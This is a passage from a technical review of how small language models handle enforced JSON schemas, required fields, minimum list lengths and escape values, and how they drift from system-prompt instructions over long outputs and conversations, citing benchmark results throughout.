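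The researchers ran the models in Ollama, a program for using models locally. Its format setting can be left off, set to JSON mode, or given a schema to enforce. The researchers combined these settings with prompts that either included the schema and an example or did not mention the structure. The table totals the results for the 22 models, with the paper's abbreviations in brackets.

| Prompt | Format setting | Fully correct records | Wrong values or extra keys | Missing keys or values | No usable record |
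|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No structure given | JSON mode (J) | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Schema and example | Off (P) | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Schema and example | JSON mode (PJ) | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| No structure given | Schema (J+) | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Schema and example | Schema (PJ+) | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

Each row covers 21,890 outputs. The two middle columns of results count individual faults, so one record can contribute several. The software tried to extract records from any surrounding text, so a code fence did not necessarily count as a failure.

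Prompting alone (P) gave fully correct records for 36% of emails, and adding an enforced schema (PJ+) gave 35%. Enforcing the schema almost eliminated unusable outputs and cut missing keys and values by 59%, but it increased wrong values and extra keys by 46%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) also found that enforced schemas shifted small models' errors into valid records with wrong answers.

Adding JSON mode to the prompt (PJ) reduced unusable outputs but more than quadrupled missing keys and values. The paper does not explain this, though JSON mode accepts incomplete or even empty objects. Enforcing a schema without describing it in the prompt (J+) produced fewer correct records than doing both, so a developer who enforces a schema should still include it in the prompt.

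To choose the best strategy for each model, Tenckhoff and colleagues gave 10 points for a correct record and subtracted 1 for each wrong value or extra key, 2 for each missing item and 15 for an unusable output. Prompting alone scored highest for 11 models, prompting with an enforced schema for 8, and prompting with JSON mode for 3. But across all models, the enforced schema scored 53,200 points in total and prompting alone scored 34,026. Prompting alone works slightly better for many models but very badly for a few, especially Phi-3 and Phi-3.5.

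### Results by model size

Tenckhoff and colleagues used two main measures to compare models. One gives partial credit for each record:

field score = 0.25 × F1 for keys + 0.75 × F1 for values

Values that nearly match the correct text earn some credit, as do numbers written as text. The other measure rewards only fully correct records and lowers the result when outputs are unusable:

record score = (correct ÷ tests) × (1 − unusable ÷ tests)

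The overall score is the average of the two. The table gives results for prompting alone.

| Model | Field score | Record score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Phi-3.5 3.8B | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
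| Qwen3 4B | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B (above the limit for "small") | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 32B (large) | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (large) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o (large, hosted) | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The field scores are all close to 0.9 or above, but not even GPT-4o got much more than half of the records fully right. This is partly because one wrong field makes the whole record wrong. The strict standard probably also contributes, since a record can fail over a harmless difference in wording in a free-text field, such as the description of an IT problem.

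The 11 larger models did better on average, with a mean record score of 0.43 compared with 0.26 for the 11 small ones. But size predicted individual models' scores poorly. Qwen3 1.7B beat Qwen3 8B, and Phi-4-mini did far better than Phi-3.5, which has the same number of parameters.

The type of error also changed with model size. With prompting alone, 37% of DeepSeek-R1 1.5B's flawed records lacked a key. At 7 billion parameters, only 1% did, but 92% contained a wrong value. Larger models also make more errors in values than in structure. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models, many of them large or hosted. Most scored above 0.95 on structure, but value accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.83.

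### Whether strategy mattered more than size

*LLMStructBench* claims in its abstract that strategy matters more than model size, but in its conclusion only that strategy and model architecture matter at least as much as size. Which matters more depends on the strategies and models compared.

Telling the model which keys to use makes the largest difference between strategies. When the software used JSON mode and the prompt did not mention the structure, only 10% of records were fully correct. The three strategies that gave the schema in the prompt produced 31% to 36% fully correct records, a range smaller than the average difference between small and larger models.

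For some small models, though, enforcing a schema in addition to prompting helped a lot. Phi-3 3.8B produced almost no correct records with prompting alone but got 298 of 995 right with the schema enforced as well. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B improved from about 17% to 39%. The DeepSeek models with 7 billion parameters or more did slightly worse under enforcement, producing 2 to 13% more flawed records.

Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, found that size mattered more among the smallest models. They tested 15 open-weight models with six ways of prompting on medical reports and scored whether the extracted values were right. With the best prompt for each model, models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer averaged 0.57. Those from 8 to 27 billion averaged 0.77, almost the same as models above 150 billion (0.78).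 The most effective prompting method, which split the task into smaller questions, improved on a plain prompt by about 13% but took 37.6 seconds per report on powerful hardware, compared with 4.5 seconds for a prompt with a few examples.

For a model below about 2 billion parameters, or one that often drops keys, these results support both stating the schema in the prompt and enforcing it. For a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters that already returns the right keys, enforcement may make a few otherwise correct records wrong. A developer should therefore test such a model with and without enforcement on emails or messages with known answers, scoring the values as well as the structure.

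## Required fields, minimum counts and the option to leave a blank

A schema can cause a model to return false content. The council's schema requires a string for `street` and either "yes" or "no" for `reported_before`. Suppose a resident writes only "There's a huge pothole outside the school." The message doesn't name a street or mention an earlier report, but the model must fill in both fields to fit the schema. If it enters "School Lane" and "no", the record passes every automatic check, and the council sends a crew to a street the resident never named.

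*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for data extraction, distinguishes omissions from hallucinations. An omission leaves out information that the document contains. A hallucination gives a value where the correct answer is null, JSON's marker for an empty field. Requiring a field prevents the model from leaving out its key but makes the model more likely to hallucinate a value when the document has no answer.

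### Questions that the input cannot answer

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models on questions deliberately made unanswerable from the input, and varied only the answer format. In the main test, the input was a social media post with its like and reply counts but no reply text. The model had to describe how people had reacted, so any description was invented.

The models answered in one of three formats. The first was a few sentences of free text. The second was JSON that let the model fill any field with an escape value, which means "the input does not say". The escape value was `insufficient_evidence` for fields with a fixed list of values and null for the others. The third was JSON with no escape value. It required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

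| Share of outputs with an invented reaction | Free text | JSON with escape value | JSON, no escape value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (hosted) | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (hosted) | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (hosted) | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B (large) | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B (above the limit for "small") | 92% | 98% | 100% |
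| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The effect of the format is clearest in GPT-5.5. In free text it almost always said there was no reply data, but with required fields it invented a reaction all 40 times. The seven small models already invented a reaction in 91% of their free-text answers on average, so required fields could add at most 9 points. The format made a large difference to Gemma 4 E4B and Mistral 7B and little or none to the other five.

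The 100% figures in the last column also follow partly from the design. The sentiment list had no value for missing evidence, so every record that obeyed the schema counted as invented. Claude Haiku scored 0% because it refused to fill in the form and wrote an explanation. The column measures how often models obey a schema that allows no truthful answer. The middle column is more informative because a model could be truthful there and still obey the schema.

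A second test used 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment, which had to come from a fixed list, on all 20 tickets. It never invented a quote, because that field was a free string where it could write "no quote available". A fixed list leaves no room for such a note, so `reported_before` is the riskier field in the council's schema for a model that behaves like GPT-5.5.

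### Adding an escape value

Usman tested a one-line schema change that added `insufficient_evidence` to the allowed values. It reduced GPT-5.5's invented answers from 100% to 0%. Six of the seven small models stayed at 100%, and Gemma 4 E4B fell only to 92%. Usman concludes that all nine open-weight models ignored the option. That is too strong for Gemma 4 26B, which avoided inventing a reaction in 40% of its outputs. Claude Haiku invented answers more often with the option (58%) than without it, because it filled in many forms that it had previously refused.

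Usman then used constrained decoding to ensure that the escape value was among the permitted tokens and that the model could not refuse in prose. Five open-weight models, four of them small, produced 40 outputs each. Every output contained an invented reaction. No model used the escape value for the sentiment, themes or quote. For a fourth field, the level of controversy, Qwen2.5 7B used it nine times and Llama 3.1 8B used it three times.

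Usman interprets this as the models avoiding the escape value when using it would mean giving no answer. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that constrained decoding allows a token without making it probable. The same five models invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their free-text answers, so the missing replies rarely stopped them from answering in any format. The post and its thousands of likes may make "positive" a likely next word, but they give less indication of how controversial the post was. Comparing the probability of the escape value with and without the replies would help test this.

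Small models do use an escape value in some other tasks. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three Qwen3 models a request and an enforced list of ten software tools plus "None". For 200 requests in English that none of the tools suited, the models correctly chose "None" this often:

| Model | Free generation | Enforced list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 77% | 51% |
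| Qwen3 4B | 57% | 48% |

Enforcing the list made all three models choose "None" less often in English, although the option was always available. In Korean, only the 1.7B model showed a clear drop. The prompts included instructions on when to answer "None" and two worked examples with that answer, which probably made all the models choose it more often. Examples of a correct blank, like the "NA" answer in Martella and colleagues' sensor prompt, may therefore help a small model, but Lee did not test the prompt without them.

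Training also affects how models use an escape value. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, found that small models trained on examples of refusals chose an offered "unknown" option on up to 95% of science questions, though it was never correct. This supports Usman's view that training matters more than size, but also shows that a model can leave too many blanks. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that, even without such training, adding "Unknown" to true/false questions lowered three models' accuracy by 19.8 points on average, though it had little effect on multiple-choice questions. A test of an escape value therefore needs inputs that contain the answer as well as inputs that lack it.

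### Telling the model not to guess

Usman also tried a system prompt that told the model not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier free-text version of the task, this prompt cut invented answers from 39% to 4%. With required fields and no escape value, it made no difference for four of the six models tested, including both small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Phi-4 followed the instruction by returning null in every field, which broke the schema, and Claude Opus mostly refused with or without the prompt.

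With only ten outputs per model, the test can detect only large effects. No output could meet both of its requirements, so the test shows which one these models followed. Usman does not report results for the instruction with a schema that has an escape value, so the instruction may still help there.

*Demystifying Funding* (2026) used the instruction and the null option together on 101 real British research funding announcements. The prompt asked for details such as the maximum award and told the model to return null if the text did not state the answer. The best setup answered 87.7% of 489 questions correctly. Even with both measures, 47 of its 60 errors were values where the correct answer was null, and only 4 were nulls where the text had an answer. In 17 of the 47 cases the value belonged to another field, such as the total fund instead of the maximum award, and 26 values were entirely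 fabricated.

An escape value also needs a clear definition. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) tested three wordings of a prompt on hospital discharge summaries, using two hosted GPT-5.4 models. Each of 17 fields could be "yes", "no" or "not documented". Most of the disagreement between the wordings disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented", so the wording mainly affected whether the models answered "no" when a summary didn't mention something. The council would have the same problem when a resident doesn't mention an earlier report.

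### Lists with a minimum length

A schema can also require too much by setting a minimum list length, which JSON Schema calls `minItems`. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, measured what models add when a document has too few items to reach the minimum. They used 558 real documents from nine annotated datasets, including emails with requests, receipts with products and medical reports with medications. Each document contained 0 to 6 true items.

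Eight open-weight models ran on one GPU. Three were small (Qwen3.5-0.8B, 2B and 9B), and the other five have 14 to 32 billion parameters. Six more open-weight models ran on hosted services for comparison. The prompts set a number k of 1, 3 or 5, which was stated in prose, shown in the schema or enforced by the decoder. The next table gives the share of lists that were too long, meaning they had more entries than the document had true items. It covers documents with fewer than k items, for k of 3 and 5.

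| Request | All eight models | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | True items missed, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 30.9% | 55.1% | 26.3% | 17.0% |
| "Up to k" in prose | 42.7% | 50.0% | 58.9% | 34.1% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly k" in prose | 50.9% | 39.6% | 58.4% | 38.9% | 21.6% |
| Maximum displayed | 35.7% | 29.3% | 55.7% | 28.9% | 20.9% |
| Minimum displayed | 55.4% | 24.9% | 60.4% | 44.8% | 18.2% |
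| Minimum displayed, fewer allowed | 31.0% | 34.0% | 46.9% | 18.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 91.9% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 8.6% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 89.6% | 83.0% | 47.2% | 13.6% |

When the prompt displayed a minimum, the share of lists that were too long rose by about 21 percentage points. Enforcing the minimum raised the share to 90%, as expected when the decoder blocks shorter lists. Models also produced many wrong entries when the prompt gave no number, so the baseline is the first row rather than zero.

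The added entries are often hard to detect because they come from the document. When Qwen3.5-9B had to list at least three products from a receipt with only one, it added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". From an email with one request, it returned the request, another sentence and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". When a minimum was displayed, 63% of the extra entries were text from the document, but of the wrong kind. A program that searched the document for each entry would have accepted 47% of the extra entries, though it would have rejected nearly all the invented ones. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) found a similar pattern in reports on cyberattacks, even though the task set no minimum. At least 99.7% of the software vulnerabilities that three current models wrongly listed appeared in the report, but in another role.

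### What causes the padding

Barali and Paudel attribute the padding to models treating the minimum as a target and adding items when the document has too few. Their controls support this explanation. Showing a minimum did not lengthen lists when the document already had enough items. Showing a maximum also put a number in the schema, but it barely changed the share of lists that were too long. On documents for which models had listed the right number of items without being given a number, they padded 35% of lists when given a minimum, compared with 5% when given a maximum.

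The padding is an error only if the instruction to list all the items takes priority over the schema's minimum. Barali and Paudel decided before the main run that it does. Their main measure, the change in list length for the same document and model, does not depend on that decision.

Most schemas with a minimum set it to 1. Barali and Paudel counted such minimums in 9,542 public schemas and found that 7.7% required at least one entry in a list of strings or objects, while 0.3% required two or more. A minimum of 1 causes errors when the document has no items to list. On the 105 such documents, models listed something 35% of the time with no minimum, 42% with a displayed minimum of 1 and 82% with an enforced one.

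The two smallest models did not clearly lengthen their lists when the schema displayed a minimum, but this does not mean that they resist padding. Qwen3.5-0.8B often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, and the scoring program counted these outputs as empty lists. This happened in 67% of outputs with a displayed minimum and 54% with no number, so the minimum appeared to shorten the lists. In pairs of outputs that a more lenient parser could read, a minimum raised the share of overlong lists by 7 percentage points. Qwen3.5-2B's lists already averaged nine entries more than the true count when the prompt gave no number. The minimum added 0.6 entries, too small a change to distinguish from chance in such variable output.

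The remedies worked better for the larger models. Allowing "N/A" under an enforced minimum roughly halved the padding for Qwen3.5-9B but barely helped the two smallest models, which also ignored the escape value in *PhantomFill*. Adding "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones" brought average padding below the baseline but raised the share of true items that models missed from 17% to 24%.

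Reasoning made the problem worse for Qwen3.5-9B. With a displayed minimum, the share of lists that were too long rose from about 45% to 82%, even though the model noted in its reasoning for almost 90% of the padded lists that there were too few items. When short lists were sent back to Qwen3.5-9B with the validator's error message, the share of those lists that were too long rose from 10% to 69%. Developers who retry after errors should therefore make sure that every document can satisfy the rule behind the error.

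### Changing the schema

These results support a simple rule: require a value only if every input contains one, and set a minimum count only if every input has that many items. Suppose the council also wants a list of the things each resident asks for. This schema demands answers that some messages do not contain:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "street": {"type": "string"},
    "reported_before": {"enum": ["yes", "no"]},
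    "requests": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"},
      "minItems": 1
    }
  },
  "required": ["street", "reported_before", "requests"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The revised version allows a blank in each field:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "street": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "reported_before": {"enum": ["yes", "no", "not_stated"]},
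    "requests": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"}
    }
  },
  "required": ["street", "reported_before", "requests"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keys are still required, but the model can now fill each one truthfully when a message lacks the information. A validator can then tell a deliberate blank from a forgotten key. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide has the same rule for its hosted models. Every key must be required, and a field is made optional by letting it also accept null. Neither *PhantomFill* nor *Padding to k* tested letting the model leave out the key.

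The prompt should say when to leave a field blank. For example, `reported_before` should be "no" only when residents say they have not reported the problem before. The prompt should also say that `requests` may be empty. The evidence gives little reason to expect these changes to be enough for a model below about 3 billion parameters. The developer can test this by deleting the street from some real messages and counting how often the model still supplies one. If it often does, code can reject any street that does not appear in the message. Code cannot check `reported_before` this way, so if the model keeps guessing its value, the council is better off removing the field and asking the resident.

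## Drift in long outputs and conversations, and what repeating the instruction does

Models often follow a system prompt less reliably after ten exchanges or a hundred records than at the start. This is partly because of how they weight earlier text, and the obvious remedies are to give the instruction more weight or to repeat it.

### Attention and a growing text

To compute the next token, a language model uses attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. The weights always add up to 100%, so the average token gets less weight as the text gets longer.

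If a model spread its attention equally over all tokens, an instruction of P tokens followed by i other tokens would receive P ÷ (P + i) of the attention. A 100-token instruction would get 50% after 100 more tokens, 10% after 900 and 2% after 4,900. Real models weight tokens unequally, and each of their many attention heads computes its own weights, so the actual share can be much higher or lower.

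### The attention-decay hypothesis

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured drift by letting two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt. For example, the prompt might tell the copy playing the user to be very happy and the copy under test to reply in French.

Afterwards, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?" and had the model answer again. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, for instance by the probability that it was in French. Because the test question never became part of the conversation, it could not reinforce the instructions in later rounds.

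In 200 such conversations, Llama 2 70B, a large model, gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the other copy's. It had never received that prompt, so it must have picked up the behavior from the other copy's messages.

To look for a cause of drift, Li and colleagues tracked how much attention one head of the smaller Llama 2 7B gave to the system prompt in 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next exchange. They called this attention decay and proposed that it contributes to drift. If the head had weighted all tokens equally, the share would have declined smoothly, so the number of tokens alone does not explain the sharp drops. They explain the drops using a simplified model, in which a language model's own tokens stay close to the earlier text in its internal representation, while a user's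 messages introduce unrelated material.

The evidence showed only that drift and attention decay occur together, and it came from models of different sizes. Li and colleagues therefore also tried to reverse the decay. Their method, split-softmax, takes the share of attention on the system prompt, π, and replaces it with a larger one:

new share = πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1

It then scales down the other weights to keep the total at 100%. With k = 0.5, a 4% share becomes 20%, and a 25% share becomes 50%.

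The researchers compared split-softmax on Llama 2 70B with two alternatives. One repeated the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two results. All three methods improved compliance but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax did at least as well as the alternatives overall. It worked better early in the conversation, but repeating the system prompt worked better in the later rounds, where drift is worst. The comparison used only five system prompts, in 20 pairings.

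### How the effect of a prompt fades

Attention weights are an indirect measure, because a model can give a token a large weight and take little information from it. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) instead measures how much of a prompt remains in a model's internal activations. Xiang added the same human-written text to two prompts that differed in some way, such as by one word. Any remaining difference in the activations therefore had to come from the prompts.

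In trained models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference after t tokens shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in all but the first layers. Each time the text doubled in length, the difference shrank by about a third. In the smallest model, replacing the whole sentence had a larger initial effect than changing a single word, but both effects faded at about the same relative rate.

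Xiang also proved that the difference must eventually disappear in models of this general design, provided that their activations meet a technical condition:

difference ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) ÷ t

Here P is the length of the prompt, L is the number of layers and C is a constant that depends on the model. For large t, the division by t outweighs the logarithm, so the limit approaches zero. But C is so large in trained models that the formula sets no useful limit for texts of ordinary length. The measured rates are more informative in practice.

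An instruction can still have an effect through the text it has already produced. When Xiang let Qwen2.5-0.5B continue different prompts freely, a simple classifier could not identify from the text after 512 tokens which of two words the prompt had contained. It could still identify the prompt's language 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Text in one language is likely to continue in that language, regardless of how much of the original prompt remains.

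A batch of records probably works the same way. Thirty clean records serve as examples for the next one, which helps preserve the format. But a record with an extra key also becomes an example, so that error can spread to later records.

### Adding attention in small models

Xiang tested a remedy similar to split-softmax on two small models. It adds a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens before the software converts the scores into percentages:

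bonus = s × ln((q + 1) ÷ P)

In this formula, q is the current position in the text, P is the length of the prompt, and s sets the strength. The bonus grows as the text gets longer, to offset the prompt's shrinking share. With a 20-token prompt and s = 0.5, the prompt's tokens get ten times their usual weight at position 2,000, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 100%.

Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote 2,048-token outputs under a system prompt that required it to answer only in French. An attention bonus that increased over time, with strength s = 0.5, raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the bonus raised the share from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the strength. A constant bonus with the same average size worked as well for the 1.5B model, so the benefit there came from the extra attention and not from increasing it over time.

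The bonus also made the model write about its instruction, which Xiang calls instruction echo. In the 1.5B model, the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The fixed length exaggerated this, because the model had to keep writing after its story had ended. The constant bonus caused less echo. For the council, an echo such as "I have used only the allowed keys" after a record would be as harmful as any other text outside the JSON.

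A more realistic test used eight-turn conversations in which the user asked in English for the next chapter of a story and the 1.5B model could end its replies naturally. Each row of the table covers 32 conversations.

| Extra attention to the system prompt | Conversations entirely in French | French share in the last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 81–87% (all turns after the first) |
| Growing bonus, weaker | 27 | 90% |
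| Growing bonus, stronger | 29 | 96% |
| Constant bonus, weaker | 27 | 94% |
| Constant bonus, stronger | 28 | 94% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The best setting kept only four more conversations in French than using no bonus, and the constant and growing versions were about equal. The extra echo appeared mainly in the first reply, and replies were about 10% shorter.

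The row without a bonus also shows only modest drift, with a French share of 90% in the first reply and between 81% and 87% afterwards. Much of the failure was therefore present from the start. A developer who sees English in the sixth reply should check how often English appears in first replies before attributing it to the length of the conversation.

Both split-softmax and Xiang's bonus change how the software computes attention. They are not available to a developer who can change only the prompt.

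### Forgetting and not obeying

A model that breaks an instruction late in a conversation may be unable to recall it, or may be able to repeat it but not follow it. Han (2025), in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, tested both possibilities with about 1,100 conversations. In one task, models had to repeat an earlier instruction, such as the third. In others, they had to apply earlier instructions, such as by keeping a phone number secret or recommending a recipe that suited the user's diet.

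GPT-4o, a large hosted model, was good at repeating instructions. It averaged 0.82 on a measure of word overlap where 1 is a perfect match, and 61% of its answers matched perfectly. Yet its scores on five of the nine tasks fell as conversations grew longer. Han concludes that the model could retrieve the instructions but failed to track and follow them.

Han also examined attention in two conversations where Llama 3.2 Instruct failed. In one, the model attended mostly to the latest message, which asked for a detailed reply, and little to an earlier instruction to keep information secret. Two examples are too few to show how common this is. A small model may be worse than GPT-4o at repeating its instructions.

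Repeating an instruction on request is also easier than applying it unprompted, because the request directs the model's attention to the instruction in a way that an ordinary message, such as one about a broken lamp, does not. A model can therefore retrieve an instruction in full even when the instruction has little influence on most of its replies, which is consistent with Xiang's measurements. This makes asking a model to state its rules a poor test of whether it will follow them.

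### Constraints that build up over a conversation

In some conversations, the user adds new constraints at every turn. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 816 problems of this kind, including schedules and seating plans. A user might say that Bob is unavailable on Tuesday, then add further constraints over four to ten turns. After each turn, the model had to give a complete plan that met every constraint so far.

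The software kept a running list of the conditions, and a solver (a program that checks logical constraints exactly) tested for two kinds of failure. One was a contradiction, meaning that no plan could satisfy the whole list. The other, which Kawada calls satisfiable drift, occurred when the list was consistent but the model's plan broke it, for example by putting Bob on Tuesday.

Qwen3-8B, the only small model of the four, was right 72% of the time at the first turn and 6% at the tenth, even after up to two retries with feedback. The large gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% to 40%. Drift accounted for 98% to 100% of the remaining errors in each model. None of Qwen3-8B's 3,970 wrong answers involved a contradiction.

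There were almost no contradictions, partly because Kawada generated only conditions that were compatible with each other. A contradiction could arise only if the software recorded a condition wrongly.

The steep decline could happen even if models kept track of older conditions, because a plan at the tenth turn must satisfy ten turns' worth of conditions. If Qwen3-8B had a 72% chance of satisfying each turn's conditions, however old, and the failures were independent, it would satisfy all of them 4% of the time (0.72 to the tenth power), close to the actual 6%. For gpt-oss-120b, the same calculation gives 48%, compared with an actual 40%. Difficulty also plays a part, since Qwen3-8B got 12% of the seating plans right across all turns, compared with 43% of the logic puzzles.

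The results show that a booking system has to check each plan against every stored condition, as well as checking that the conditions are consistent. A system that checked only for consistency would miss almost all of these errors.

### Keeping to an allowed topic

A system prompt can also restrict what a chatbot talks about. The council might want its chatbot to discuss only street problems. The Nvidia study *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) tested such restrictions with conversations in nine areas, including banking and travel. The researchers inserted distractors, user messages meant to lead the chatbot away from its task. The system prompt told the models to answer these with a fixed apology.

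Language models wrote most of the distractors, but for a harder test, two experts wrote five for each of 20 banking conversations.

| Model | Human-written distractors deflected | On-topic messages answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (large) | 5% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 16% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (large, hosted) | 53% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on the Nvidia data | 81% | 99.5% |

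Subtle changes of subject are harder to detect than abrupt ones. After a customer books a flight to Miami, a request for a book recommendation is clearly off topic, but a question about beaches near Miami seems like a natural next step. Mixtral deflected 47% of the distractors written by GPT-4, which tended to be more abrupt, and only 5% of those written by people. However, only about half of the human-written distractors broke rules about the topic, while the rest broke rules about tone or the order of the conversation.

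The scoring probably exaggerates the benefit of fine-tuning. A program searched for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario", so it could miss a reply that redirected the customer in other words, whereas the fine-tuned models had learned the exact apology. Nearly all models became more susceptible to distractors in longer conversations.

A later test with a different scoring method found similarly low rates for small models. Suh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *EnSToM*, used 550 off-topic and 550 on-topic messages from the banking conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply refused or engaged. They also tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it writes. The pattern is the average difference between the activations when the model refuses an off-topic request and when it answers one.

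| Model and method | Off-topic messages refused | On-topic messages answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, prompt only | 28% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B, constant steering | 80% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B, EnSToM | 71% | 90% |
| Ministral 8B, prompt only | 25% | 98% |
| Ministral 8B, EnSToM | 63% | 91% |

Steering at a constant strength pushes the model towards refusing every message, including on-topic ones. EnSToM adjusts the strength for each message based on how uncertain the model is about the next token at one of its layers, because this uncertainty tends to differ between on-topic and off-topic messages. This recovers most of the on-topic answers that constant steering loses.

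Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common off-topic messages are. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages to the council are off topic. At the rates for Llama 2 7B, the model with prompting alone would answer about 36 of these and wrongly refuse about 59 legitimate messages. With EnSToM, it would answer only about 15 off-topic messages but refuse about 100 legitimate ones, making more errors in total. The council would probably rather answer about 20 more off-topic messages than refuse about 40 more legitimate ones.

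All the small models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may stay on topic better. Still, the results are a reason to test a system prompt instruction on subtle distractors before relying on it.

### Reminders during a conversation

A developer who can change only the prompt can repeat the instruction as the conversation goes on. Li and colleagues found that this method worked best in the later rounds. But repeating a 300-token system prompt before each of eight messages adds 2,400 tokens, more than half of the 4,096-token memory that Oliveira describes as typical on a phone.

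A reminder can also make a small model worse. In one of Kawada's tests, having the software restate the running list of conditions at every turn lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 28.2% to 25.2%, a statistically significant drop. Among the large models, it raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by about 2 points and lowered gpt-oss-120b's by about the same amount. Kawada suggests that the list, which could take up to 3,000 tokens, left the small model too little room to work out an answer, but did not test this.

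### Repeating the whole prompt

Repetition can help even in a single exchange. A model processes each token using only the text before it. If a resident's message comes before the list of allowed values, the model processes the message before it can use the list. If the software sends the whole prompt twice, the model can use the entire first copy when it processes each token in the second.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, through the providers' own services. When the models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt gave significantly better answers in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse ones in none. Their threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would produce only three or four significant results in each direction.

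The largest gains came on tasks designed to suit the method. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97% when it was asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, with the question after the list. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the improvement came from the repeated content rather than the extra length. On multiple-choice questions, repetition helped more when the options came before the question. A developer may therefore get part of the benefit by putting the allowed values before the message.

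Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Reasoning often begins by restating the request, which has a similar effect. Repetition did not make the outputs longer, and it delayed them only for very long prompts to the Claude models. On a phone, doubling the prompt's length may noticeably increase processing time.

These results concern correct answers to single questions. Leviathan and colleagues did not measure compliance with constraints, and they left conversations for future work.

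### Repeating only the instruction

When the rest of the prompt is long, copying only the instruction adds less text than copying the whole prompt. Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, tested this on 300 medical multiple-choice questions with seven models. The smallest, Gemma 3 12B, is just above the limit for "small". The instruction required eight headed sections in a fixed order, with no answer before the third section. A program checked whether each response completed all eight.

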